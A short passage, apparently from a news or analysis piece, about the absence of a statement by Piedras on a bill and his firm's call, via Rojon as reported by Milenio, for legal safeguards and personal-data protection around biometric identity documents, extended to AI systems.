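No statement by Piedras on the bill is known. The nearest comment from his firm is Rojon's call for a clear legal framework, solid institutions and strict protection of personal data for biometric identity documents, as Milenio reported. The same demands would also make sense for AI systems that process personal data.
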